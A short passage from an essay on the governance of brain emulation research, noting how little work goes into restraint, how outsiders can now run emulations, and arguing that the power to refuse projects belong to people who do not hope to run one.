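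But few people in the field seem to work on restraint. At the Foresight workshop, Sandberg stressed the need to consider ethics and security early. The participants then voted to give the three small development grants to a comparison of scanning methods, an emulation of a very simple set of neurons, and brain-computer interfaces for AI safety. Zanichelli and colleagues left ethics out of their survey of the field because the survey was mainly technical. 80,000 Hours said it knew of nobody working full time on whether emulation was worth pursuing.

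People outside the field can now run emulations. Ye works in electrical engineering, and a single student with an AI model put a fly into *Minecraft*. An agreement among 500 specialists would not bind either of them. He Jiankui's colleagues disapproved privately, but that did not stop him. Researchers understand the models best, so they could write most of the licence conditions, but the power to refuse a project should belong to someone who doesn't hope to run one.
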